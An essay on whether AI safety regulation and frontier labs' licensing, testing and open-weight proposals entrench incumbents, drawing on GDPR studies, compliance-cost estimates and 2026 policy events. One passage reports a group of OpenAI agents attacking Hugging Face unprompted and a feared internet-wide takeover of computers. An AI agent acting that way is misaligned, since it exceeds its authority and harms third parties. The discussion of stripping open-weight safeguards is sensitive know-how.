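INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) summarises a study by the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, who compared venture deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the number of monthly deals fell by 26.1% for EU startups relative to American ones, and by 30.3% for those up to three years old. The effect was strongest in the first six months and partly lasted into the next six.

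This comparison would overstate Europe's loss if investors moved money from Europe to America, because American deals would rise while European ones fell. But a comparison with countries other than the United States gave similar results, so such a shift probably doesn't explain most of the decline. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) later found that deals led by American investors in EU startups fell by 20.63% relative to deals in American startups. Deals by EU investors fell by 12.98%, but that change was not statistically significant. American investors also joined more deals led by Europeans, who could presumably judge the new legal risk better. Much of the effect thus seems to come from uncertainty about what the law required, particularly among distant investors. This suggests that clear rules would do less damage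 than equally strict but vague ones.

Wagman, whose work Perault has cited, co-wrote both venture studies, but separate teams have found effects in other markets. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies that supply them with advertising, audience measurement and other services. One week after the law became enforceable, websites had cut their links to these suppliers by 15%. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook accounted for the increase.

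By the end of 2018, both changes had disappeared overall. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided that the law was less dangerous than they had feared. In advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, concentration was still 6.3% higher at the end of 2018.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may prefer large suppliers because they expect better products or better compliance from them. AI customers could do the same, even where the law exempts small developers. A bank choosing a model might favour a lab that publishes a safety framework under California law over a startup that is not required to write one. The startup could then have to pay for compliance voluntarily or lose the customer.

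The largest effects are in smartphone apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of apps left the store when GDPR took effect, and launches of new apps fell by 47.2%. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app.

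The higher cost kept out future hits as well as worthless apps, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the law would reduce the total benefit users get from apps by 32%, before counting any gain in privacy. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the law reaches developers worldwide and the economists had trouble finding unaffected apps for comparison.

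These studies are strong evidence that regulation can keep new companies out and favour large ones, at least for a while, but they are a poor guide to the effects of frontier safety laws. The GDPR applies to companies of all sizes and restricts the data many of them built their business on, so it raised their costs and lowered their revenue. A law that made only the largest AI developers publish safety documents would not do either to an ordinary startup. The GDPR is more like broad AI laws that regulate any company using AI to make decisions.

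### What AI rules cost to comply with

There is little good data on the costs and benefits of AI laws, as even a16z admits. In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) of a16z argue that a patchwork of state laws favours large platforms with money to spare. They also acknowledge that judges asked to weigh the costs and benefits of such laws rarely have systematic data on either. They propose that companies report their compliance costs anonymously to the Commerce Department, which would let outsiders check the firm's central complaint.

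One of the few estimates so far of the cost of complying with a frontier AI law comes from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* describes asking several language models to read the RAISE Act bill and estimate how long a frontier company would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or roughly the work of one full-time employee. At $200 an hour, this would cost between $214,000 and $562,000. The upper figure is about 0.1% of revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million.

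AEI's earlier paper *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable" and compares official estimates with ones from language models. For a Californian rule on risk assessments, the government estimated 120 hours of work in the first year, while two of the models gave estimates of 400 to 580. If the estimate for New York were also too low by a factor of five, the cost would be just under $3 million, still well below the $5 million in the worked example. But staff hours leave out other expenses, such as outside audits, better security and delayed releases.

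Broad laws may cost an ordinary company as much as a frontier law costs a frontier lab. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* applied the same method to AB 1018, a bill with definitions so broad that a state agency warned they might cover Excel workbooks. The cost estimates from the language models varied widely but were put at $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years, or $200,000 to $600,000 a year. A startup with $5 million in annual revenue would lose 4% to 12% of it. An investor mainly worried about costs to small companies should therefore oppose bills like this one more strongly than SB 53.

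Published cost estimates for Europe's AI Act are higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites figures of up to €400,000 for some AI systems and up to 17% on top of development costs. The burden depends on the size of the project, since €400,000 would add 17% to a project of about €2.4 million but only 0.04% to one of €1 billion.

### Training costs and small added barriers

Training costs are a far larger barrier for frontier developers than any of these bills. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that training cost about $50,000 for GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts programmes for the current generation in the hundreds of millions of dollars and projects $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. The cost of a final training run has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. At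 that rate, the cost of a $300 million run rises by about $1 million a day, more than the highest estimate of the first-year cost of complying with New York's bill.

Scale explains most of the concentration among frontier developers. The number of companies able to train frontier models was shrinking long before California enacted the first American frontier safety law in 2025. A fixed compliance cost excludes only companies that are already close to giving up, and a company that has raised $1 billion to train a model is unlikely to stop over $500,000 in compliance costs.

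Small barriers still matter when success is unpredictable, as Janßen and colleagues found with apps. This argument is strong for companies that are cheap to start. App developers who expect to earn a few thousand dollars may drop their ideas over a small legal bill, including one that would have been a hit. The argument is much weaker for frontier training, where investors have to commit hundreds of millions of dollars before they learn whether a model will succeed. Startups that adapt existing models or train smaller ones fall in between, and they are the companies to watch if lawmakers lower the thresholds or write broader laws.

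Regulation may also keep newcomers out after the economic barrier has fallen. If better chips and methods made today's frontier models cheap to train, newcomers could catch up unless rules written for the largest companies still applied to them. Salop and Scheffman observed that a dominant firm can often raise its rivals' costs irreversibly, and Yandle thought full deregulation was rare because those who gain from regulation defend their gains. A threshold set in computing operations could create this problem because more companies will cross it as computing gets cheaper. A rule that also set a revenue threshold would still exempt companies with few sales.

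The comparison with training costs is also misleading when a rule makes developers wait for permission. Paperwork costs about the same however expensive the model is, but the cost of waiting grows with the investment. A lab that rents $1 billion worth of computing a year would waste $250 million during a three-month review if it had no other use for the machines. An established lab could use them to serve customers of its existing models or to start training the next one. A newcomer waiting to release its first model would have no customers and would have to pay for the computing with its investors' money.

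## The labs' proposals for licensing and mandatory testing

Publishing safety documents costs a frontier lab very little relative to its revenue, but waiting for permission to release a model could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. A leading lab that asks for licensing or mandatory testing is therefore either accepting a substantial cost or expecting its competitors to lose more. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all made such proposals. The proposals differ in which competitors would have to comply and who would decide whether a model passes.

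### OpenAI: from a licence to a test with a deadline

Altman's written evidence to Congress was more tentative than his call for a licensing agency at the May 2023 hearing. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, asked the government to "consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Licensing is the stricter of the two, because a company has to wait for approval rather than only tell the government what it is doing. Under his proposal, developers of models above the threshold would test them before release, bring in outside testers and publish the results. Experts from many organisations would write and update the safety standards.

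A capability threshold does not exempt small companies, so a startup with no revenue that found a cheap way to build a very capable model would need a licence just as OpenAI would. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, and had let outside experts probe it for dangerous abilities. A law that required the same of everyone would have added little to OpenAI's costs while slowing any competitor that hoped to release sooner.

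The licence would also have been a risk for OpenAI, because it would have covered development as well as release, and a refusal could have stopped the company's next training run. Even so, of all the labs' proposals, this one best fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, because newcomers would have needed permission under standards that the leading developer was well placed to influence.

Altman's later position fits the theory less well. By May 2025 OpenAI had more serious competitors than in 2023, so a company seeking protection should have wanted licensing more. Instead he asked senators for regulation that "does not slow us down". Perhaps he no longer thought the protection was worth the delay, or saw no point in proposing a licensing agency to a new administration that disliked regulation.

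OpenAI's 2026 plan falls between these two positions. Developers would have to submit each frontier model to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before releasing it. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. If two labs submitted models in the same month and CAISI had enough staff to examine only one, the other could be released before its test was finished.

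The deadline largely answers the complaint that models would queue for approval, because an understaffed agency could not delay a release indefinitely. It also makes the test a weak barrier to entry, since a startup could rely on the same deadline. OpenAI would get a predictable release date and the credibility of a government test, and would risk little more than a short delay and an embarrassing result. The plan would protect both incumbents and the public less than a licence would.

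### Anthropic: outside evaluators and a power to block

In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that new AI models should have to pass safety tests before public release, but Anthropic later settled on asking for transparency. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei says the dangers were too unclear in 2023 and 2024 to write good rules about, and that early legislation could have produced pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. He says this had happened several times with Anthropic's voluntary safety policies. He thinks that if a company sets its requirements too early, the ones that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance effort. Investors who oppose AI regulation could use the same argument.

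Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws in California and New York in 2025 and in Illinois in 2026. Amodei now thinks the evidence is strong enough to justify going beyond transparency laws, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, proved very capable at cyberattacks.

The framework that Anthropic published with the essay does not create a single government exam. Each developer would design and run its own tests for the four listed dangers and publish a summary. An independent evaluator would then examine the models and the safeguards and publish a review. A government agency could step in on any of four grounds:

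- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's finds a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further covered models until it fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. In the version that gives the agency the least discretion, it could not act on its own assessment of a model's danger. Enforcement would then depend heavily on the evaluators, and Anthropic acknowledges that companies might shop for lenient ones. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Without a system like this, a large lab could become its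 evaluator's main customer.

The rules would apply only to developers that exceed the computing threshold and either the revenue or the spending threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, this covers only a small number of companies. Anthropic's most obvious gain is over the others in that group. It already publishes reports of the kind the framework requires, and the law would make its largest rivals do the same. This benefits Anthropic commercially, but mostly against companies like OpenAI, Google and Meta. It gives Anthropic little advantage over a startup with 20 employees.

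Anthropic could also lose a lot. According to Bloomberg figures that Kahn cites, its annualised revenue rose by about $6 billion a month, from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion in August. If a blocked release delayed that growth by a month, Anthropic would earn about $500 million less in each later month until it caught up. The framework's fines would grow with a company's worldwide revenue, so the largest labs would pay the most.

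### Slowing the frontier

In September 2026, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group behaving in the same way could take over computers across the whole internet.

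His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of continuous access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this straight away, whatever others did, and asked governments to require it of its competitors.
2. Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
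3. Democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

The second step raises the most difficult question about motives, because competition law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic wants to help set the speed of a race it is currently winning. Anthropic was also preparing to go public and telling people that its potential market was worth $30 trillion.

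Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on whom it slows. Suppose a challenger is six months behind. If a rule halves everyone's rate of progress, the challenger needs a year to reach the leader's present level, and the gap in capability stays the same. If the rule halves only the leader's rate, the challenger still reaches that level in six months. In that time the leader makes only three months' worth of normal progress, so the gap halves.

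Amodei says Anthropic prefers the second kind of rule, which would slow the best models and leave those catching up alone. Such a rule would go against Anthropic's commercial interest. But his September plan refers to limits on frontier companies in general, and leading labs negotiating those limits would have strong reason to choose the first kind.

A lab might also ask for a rule that costs it money because it sincerely wants to be bound by it, provided its rivals are too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes labs that see a need to slow down but cannot risk doing it alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off cooperating, but each does better by defecting whatever the others do.

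Many people besides Amodei support this view. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that employees, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, though it placed the need "at some point in the future". According to Karpf, Altman and Musk also responded favourably to Amodei's September plan. They run two of Anthropic's main competitors, so they presumably did not see the plan as an attack on them. A sceptic could reply that the plan would benefit all the large labs at the expense of everyone else.

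Despite the dilemma, a lab can slow down a little on its own. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, which is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei also concedes that Anthropic's strategy of setting an example works better when the company leads the industry, and that leading speeds the industry up. Anthropic's stated safety strategy therefore gives it the same incentive to stay ahead that its shareholders have.

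People who want stricter rules also criticized the outline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of the legal proposals but considers the safety standard that Anthropic holds up to others badly inadequate. On this view, the danger is that Anthropic could too easily comply with the law it prefers.

### Google DeepMind: an industry body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a body like FINRA, the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private body funded by the firms it regulates. It writes rules, examines firms and can expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules and supervises it. Almost every firm that sells securities to the American public has to join FINRA.

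An AI body built along the same lines could pay well enough to hire people who understand frontier models, which government agencies find difficult. It could also change its tests faster than Congress can change a law. But compulsory membership would include small developers unless the body set a size threshold. The largest labs would probably pay most of the fees and supply most of the experts, which would give them influence over the tests even without a formal majority.

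Google would gain a part in writing the rules, and in return it would give its competitors some say over its releases. It also has large profits from advertising, so it could wait for approval more easily than a company that depends on investors' money. FINRA reserves some seats on its board for small firms, which reduces the risk that big ones will dominate, and an AI body could do the same.

| Proposal | Who must comply | Who sets the tests | What the lab gains | What the lab risks |
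|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | Any developer above a capability threshold | Experts from many organisations | Rivals must test as long as it does | The government refuses a licence |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Developers of frontier models | CAISI | A predictable release date | A short delay or a bad result |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Developers above the computing threshold and a revenue or spending threshold | Developers, with outside evaluators checking | Large rivals must match its reporting | Blocked releases and fines that grow with revenue |
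| Amodei, September 2026 | Frontier companies | Embedded evaluators, using agreed standards | Time for safety work without losing customers to faster rivals | Its lead, if challengers stay exempt |
| Hassabis | Members of an industry body | The body itself | A part in writing the rules | Rivals influence its releases |

### The August 2026 exchange

In August 2026, the technology investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, that several people he trusted had heard that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker took this as evidence that Anthropic wanted to decide, together with the US government, who could use very powerful AI. Sacks called that ambition hubristic and repeated his charge of regulatory capture.

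Anthropic's communications chief called the story "complete and utter nonsense". Baker later thanked another participant on X for "setting the record straight", but argued that people found the story believable because it matched Amodei's public statements. A second-hand remark that the company denies is very weak evidence of Anthropic's motives.

Amodei replied that Silicon Valley wrongly treats all regulation as a way to concentrate power. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, just as formal courts protect vulnerable people better than a mob does. He thinks AI concentrates power anyway, because bigger models trained on more computing power work better. Outsiders can check his claim that Anthropic's proposals favour smaller competitors. He pointed to the exemptions in state laws and to the tests Anthropic had discussed with CAISI and the White House, which would be stricter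 for frontier models than for less advanced ones.

Sacks answered with his warning about queues at a "DMV for AI", and added that such an agency would handicap the United States against China because China would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn, who reported the exchange, sided mostly with Amodei. He noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite extensive regulation, and that some of China's AI rules are already stricter than American ones.

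Neither comparison quite answers Sacks. The Chinese rules that Kahn mentions cover data labelling and the marking of AI-generated content, and they do not delay a frontier model as a failed safety test would. Restaurants also don't need government approval for each new dish. Amodei's own comparison, to aircraft, is closer, but two companies dominate the market for large passenger jets. The cost of designing an airliner probably explains most of that, as training costs do in AI, but the example is unlikely to reassure someone worried about concentration.

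### The reply checked against two state laws

SB 53 exempts companies below $500 million in revenue from its main duty, the safety framework. Amodei wrote that it exempts them completely, but those that train a model above the computing threshold still have lighter notice and reporting duties. These few companies are startups trying to build frontier models, and they are the ones most likely to challenge Anthropic.

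New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold of $500 million. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), developers above it will have to publish safety frameworks from January 2027 and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A company with that much revenue can afford legal staff, without whom the shorter deadline would be hard to meet. Both laws therefore largely support Amodei on who has to comply.

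Although these two laws spare small companies a cost, they don't support the other half of his claim, that such laws slow frontier companies down. They put almost no burden on large companies, and neither makes a developer wait for government approval. The American Enterprise Institute's highest estimate for complying with New York's bill, $562,000 in the first year, is less than a thousandth of one percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue. New York's fines go up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the revenue threshold. The same percentage of Anthropic's revenue would be about $130 million.

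The 2026 framework is better evidence for that part of the claim because it includes fines that grow with revenue and a power to stop releases. It counts only revenue from AI, whereas SB 53 counts all revenue of a company and its affiliates. A startup with a rich corporate parent might therefore fall below Anthropic's revenue threshold while exceeding California's. But the framework's spending threshold and its lower computing threshold could cover well-funded challengers sooner.

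Lighter tests for models behind the frontier help a challenger only until it catches up. It then faces the same tests as Anthropic, perhaps with fewer staff and less money to survive a delay. This is fair on safety grounds, because its model is by then just as dangerous. For a venture investor, though, the stricter tests begin just as the investment is starting to pay off.

### When a voluntary scheme works as a licence

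Andreessen Horowitz argues that a scheme can have the same effect as licensing without requiring anyone to get a licence. One example is voluntary certification that protects a developer from lawsuits. Suppose a lawsuit over misuse would cost $200 million and has a 1% chance of happening each year, so the protection is worth $2 million a year on average. A large lab could decline the certificate and pay if it lost, but a startup with $50 million in the bank would go bankrupt, so its investors and customers would probably insist on the certificate.

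This is a good argument against certification with a liability shield, but Anthropic has not proposed such a shield. Under its framework, complying with federal rules would bring no immunity and no presumption against liability. In the November essay, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Amodei added that regulation should not weaken existing liability. Altman was vaguer in his 2023 testimony, calling for "incentives for full compliance" without naming them. Those incentives could have included protection from lawsuits.

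The firm's other example is a set of tests that ten large labs have shaped. Such labs know which tests their models pass and could turn their practices into requirements. A test might assume that the developer runs the model on its own servers and can monitor how customers use it, which would exclude developers who release open weights. This objection applies most directly to Hassabis's industry body and to the common standards in Amodei's September plan.

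If the ten labs write tests that every developer must pass, they could use them to keep newcomers out. If only the ten labs must pass, the more likely problem is that they would make the tests too easy. A high threshold for mandatory testing therefore protects startups from tests written by large labs, but it does not protect the public from weak tests. Involving independent experts or requiring the government to approve the tests would help with both problems.

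### June 2026: the government stops a leading lab

The government used its power over model releases almost as soon as Amodei had called for it. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) dates his essay to June 11, and on June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026), the department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw the models, which returned on July 1.

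So the first company this power hurt was Anthropic, a leading lab and the one that had campaigned hardest for regulation. At its May revenue rate, Anthropic would have taken in about $2.4 billion from all its products over those 19 days. The two models would have brought in only part of that, so the loss was smaller, but it was still far more than any American transparency law would cost. The loss doesn't seem to have done lasting damage, since Anthropic's revenue was higher by August and the company was still preparing its stock-market listing.

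The order probably helped Anthropic's competitors, but some more than others. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, according to Lawfare. Developers outside the United States had more to gain, because the order gave foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers. Kahn reports that it helped prompt the British government to study what losing access to American models would cost. The order hurt Anthropic and the startups abroad that had built products on Fable 5.

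This episode counts against the idea that a power to block releases simply protects the leader. The leader has the most advanced models, so it attracts the government's attention first. But the episode is a poor test of what Anthropic proposed. The Commerce Department used a trade power, whereas the framework would require one of four listed violations, equal treatment of developers and quick access to a court. We also can't infer what Anthropic expected from the outcome, because a company can ask for a rule hoping to gain from it and then suffer from the way the government uses its power.

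Lawfare's article describes the result as a licensing system in practice. A June executive order set up a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. But a lab that has seen the government force a competitor's models off the market may not feel free to refuse. In August Amodei said he strongly supported the reported approach of testing frontier models before release and open-weight models as they approached the frontier.

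The secrecy of the arrangement hurts newcomers more than the 30 days do. According to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026), officials were still withholding the details in early November. Large labs can learn the rules by dealing with officials regularly, while a startup approaching the frontier has to guess. A published test with a clear threshold would be better for competition than an unpublished, formally voluntary one.

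### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the companies promised protections against AI getting into systems it should not enter. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

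The signatories gave up little. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the same event, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres, which all six companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia, want. The companies got public credit for safety and political support for construction without accepting a binding law.

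The accord does not burden startups directly, since none of them signed it and it binds only its signatories. It would affect them if large customers or government buyers came to expect the same audits from every supplier, or if Congress turned the signatories' standards into law. Whoever writes those standards would then have a good deal of influence over later entrants, the situation Andreessen Horowitz warns about.

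Investors' reactions do not always match their holdings. Lonsdale, who owns shares in Anthropic, warned of an oligopoly the same month. Sacks and Baker had criticized mandatory approval in August, but the accord does not include it. Investors who object mainly to delay have little reason to fight a promise to hire auditors, while those who fear an oligopoly have more.

Amodei welcomed the accord in November for recommending steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but in the same essay he asked for legislation that would go much further. If Anthropic had wanted only the appearance of regulation, it could have stopped at the accord. Either a desire for binding rules on its rivals or sincere worry could explain why it asked for more.

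The accord's effect on its signatories should soon be easier to judge. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026), the six companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

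## Open-weight models and who gains from restricting them

A lab that runs a model on its own computers can change the model, watch how customers use it and switch it off. If the lab publishes the weights, it has no such control over the copies that other people download. Rules that assume a developer has this control therefore burden open-weight developers most, and a few would make open release impossible. Such rules could benefit closed labs, which sell access to their models and keep the weights private.

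### What a developer gives up

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains which safety measures depend on controlling access. A closed lab can monitor conversations, block dangerous requests and ban users, but a developer that publishes its weights permanently loses these options. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training.

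CAISI, the American testing centre, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), and drew the same conclusion, that people who run the model themselves can get around the safeguards, however robust they are. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model costs a few thousand dollars of computing.

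The government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 shows how restrictions affect closed and open-weight models differently. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers worldwide. An open-weight developer under the same order could have closed its download page and its own service, but copies already downloaded would have kept working.

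### Testing, shutdown and liability

A duty to test before release is the easiest of these for an open-weight developer to meet, because the developer still has the only copy of the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards.

An open-weight model may fail a test that an equally capable closed model passes. Testers of a closed model can take into account the monitoring and identity checks around it. With an open-weight model, they have to assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and they should also retrain it to see how much more dangerous it could become. If a closed model fails, its lab can add monitoring or sell only to vetted customers, whereas an open-weight developer must remove the dangerous ability from the model or keep the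 weights private. This difference is reasonable if the open model really is more dangerous, but it means a test worded identically for both can still favour closed labs.

One dispute over California's SB 1047 was whether a developer's shutdown duty should cover only the copies it runs or every copy in existence. An open-weight developer can cheaply shut down the copies it runs, but that would do little to stop a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded, and nobody can shut down all of those copies.

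Andreessen Horowitz's policy staff use the term "bans in disguise" for rules that an open-weight developer cannot obey. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, give the example of a law that makes developers revoke a user's licence, which open-source licences do not allow. They also object to early drafts of New York's RAISE Act, which covered any model deployed in the state. A developer in Texas or France cannot keep a downloadable model out of New York, so it would have had to comply or not publish the model.

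Liability for modified copies is harder to judge. Suppose each user has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing $10 million of damage that the developer must pay for. The expected cost is $100 per user a year. A closed lab that earns $1,000 from each user can afford this, and can reduce the risk by banning suspicious customers. A developer that gives its model to 100,000 people owes $10 million a year on average and earns nothing from the downloads.

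The main argument for liability is that the harm an open-weight model causes is just as real when its developer doesn't pay for it. But open-weight developers don't collect most of the benefits of their models either, so making them pay for all the harm would also prevent releases that do more good than harm. A narrower rule could make them liable only if they failed to take reasonable care before release.

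Ramaswamy and Perault would go further and exempt open-source developers from liability for misuse. They quote Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at Stability AI, who compared tracing a model's outputs to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. The comparison works for a model that drafts text but is much weaker for one that can carry out most of a cyberattack by itself.

### Cheap models and closed labs' prices

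Open-weight models are often much cheaper for startups to use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* compares models on an index of economically useful tasks. The open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 60 at $0.68 per task, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. At those prices, a startup that spends $1 million a year on Opus 5 would pay about $290,000 for the same number of tasks on GLM-5.3. The saving is about seven times the $100,000 yearly compliance cost in the earlier example of a fund. But closed models are not always more expensive. Grok 4.6, from Elon Musk's company, scored 61 at $0.84 per task, the same cost as the open-weight Kimi K3.

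Closed labs have far more money at stake in restrictions on open-weight models than in the cost of publishing safety documents. At Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion in August 2026, a 10% price cut that brought in no extra sales would cost it $6.5 billion a year. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that cheap open models could reduce profit margins at OpenAI and Anthropic just as both prepare to go public. Anthropic's revenue has so far kept growing despite this pressure.

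Some companies can afford to support free models because they make their money elsewhere. Nvidia sells the chips that run them. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) points out that users of open models could become Nvidia's main customers, because the large labs are trying to depend less on Nvidia, partly by designing their own chips. Microsoft rents out computers on which customers can run any model. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* attributes the company's support for open weights to this cloud business, Azure.

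Developers can also give a model away and still charge some of its users. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes Kimi K3, lets companies use the model internally without special conditions. But TechInformed reports that certain businesses selling access to the model must negotiate a separate agreement, which helps Moonshot protect its own paid service.

The House committee suspects that Chinese developers with state support have a long-term plan to accept heavy losses until American companies depend on them, and then raise prices. An irrevocable licence gives a startup some protection, because the startup can keep using the version it already has. It could still fall behind if later versions came with worse terms.

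### Why an investor in OpenAI might want open models

A16z owns shares in OpenAI, which would benefit from weaker competition, yet it is one of the strongest defenders of open models. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, gave one commercial reason on The a16z Show. If the frontier labs can raise three times as much money as all the companies that build on their models, he said, "they may consume the entire application layer". Those companies make up a large part of a venture firm's investments.

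Suppose a firm owns 0.1% of a closed lab worth $1 trillion, a stake of $1 billion, and $3 billion of shares in startups that use other companies' models. If open models reduce the lab's value by 10% and raise the startups' value by 10%, the firm loses $100 million on the lab and gains $300 million on the startups. If it owned 0.5% of the lab, it would lose $500 million on the lab and end up $200 million worse off overall. Whether a16z gains from open models therefore depends on how large its stakes in closed labs are compared with its other holdings.

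a16z's newest funds probably give it a reason to support open models. The firm raised $15 billion in January, and a lab already worth close to $1 trillion is unlikely to grow tenfold, so a16z needs to back successful companies while they are still small. Many of those companies will want cheap models.

### The July 2026 letter

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and said it would publish the weights by July 27. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes alarm in Silicon Valley at a free model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. American officials were already looking for ways to discourage companies from using Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings among the options.

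OpenAI's new head of strategy, Dean Ball, was unusually open about the economics. 凤凰网's *OpenAI高管批Kimi K3开源，硅谷多方驳斥其观点* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story, reports him saying that open models may slow AI down because they discourage investment in it. Ball guessed that the Trump administration would eventually create so much regulatory risk around Chinese open weights that most American companies would avoid them. Critics called this regulatory capture, and Sacks said it was unacceptable to use uncertainty as a weapon. Ball replied that he was predicting this, not recommending it, and that he supported open source until AI became too dangerous.

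On July 24, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made his first post on X to share an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models, which Lichtenberg (2026) says 25 companies had signed. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that open weights give startups advanced models without their paying frontier prices, keep customers from depending on one supplier and let many researchers look for flaws. It concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that this does not justify prohibition. It asks the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give startups and researchers more access to computing.

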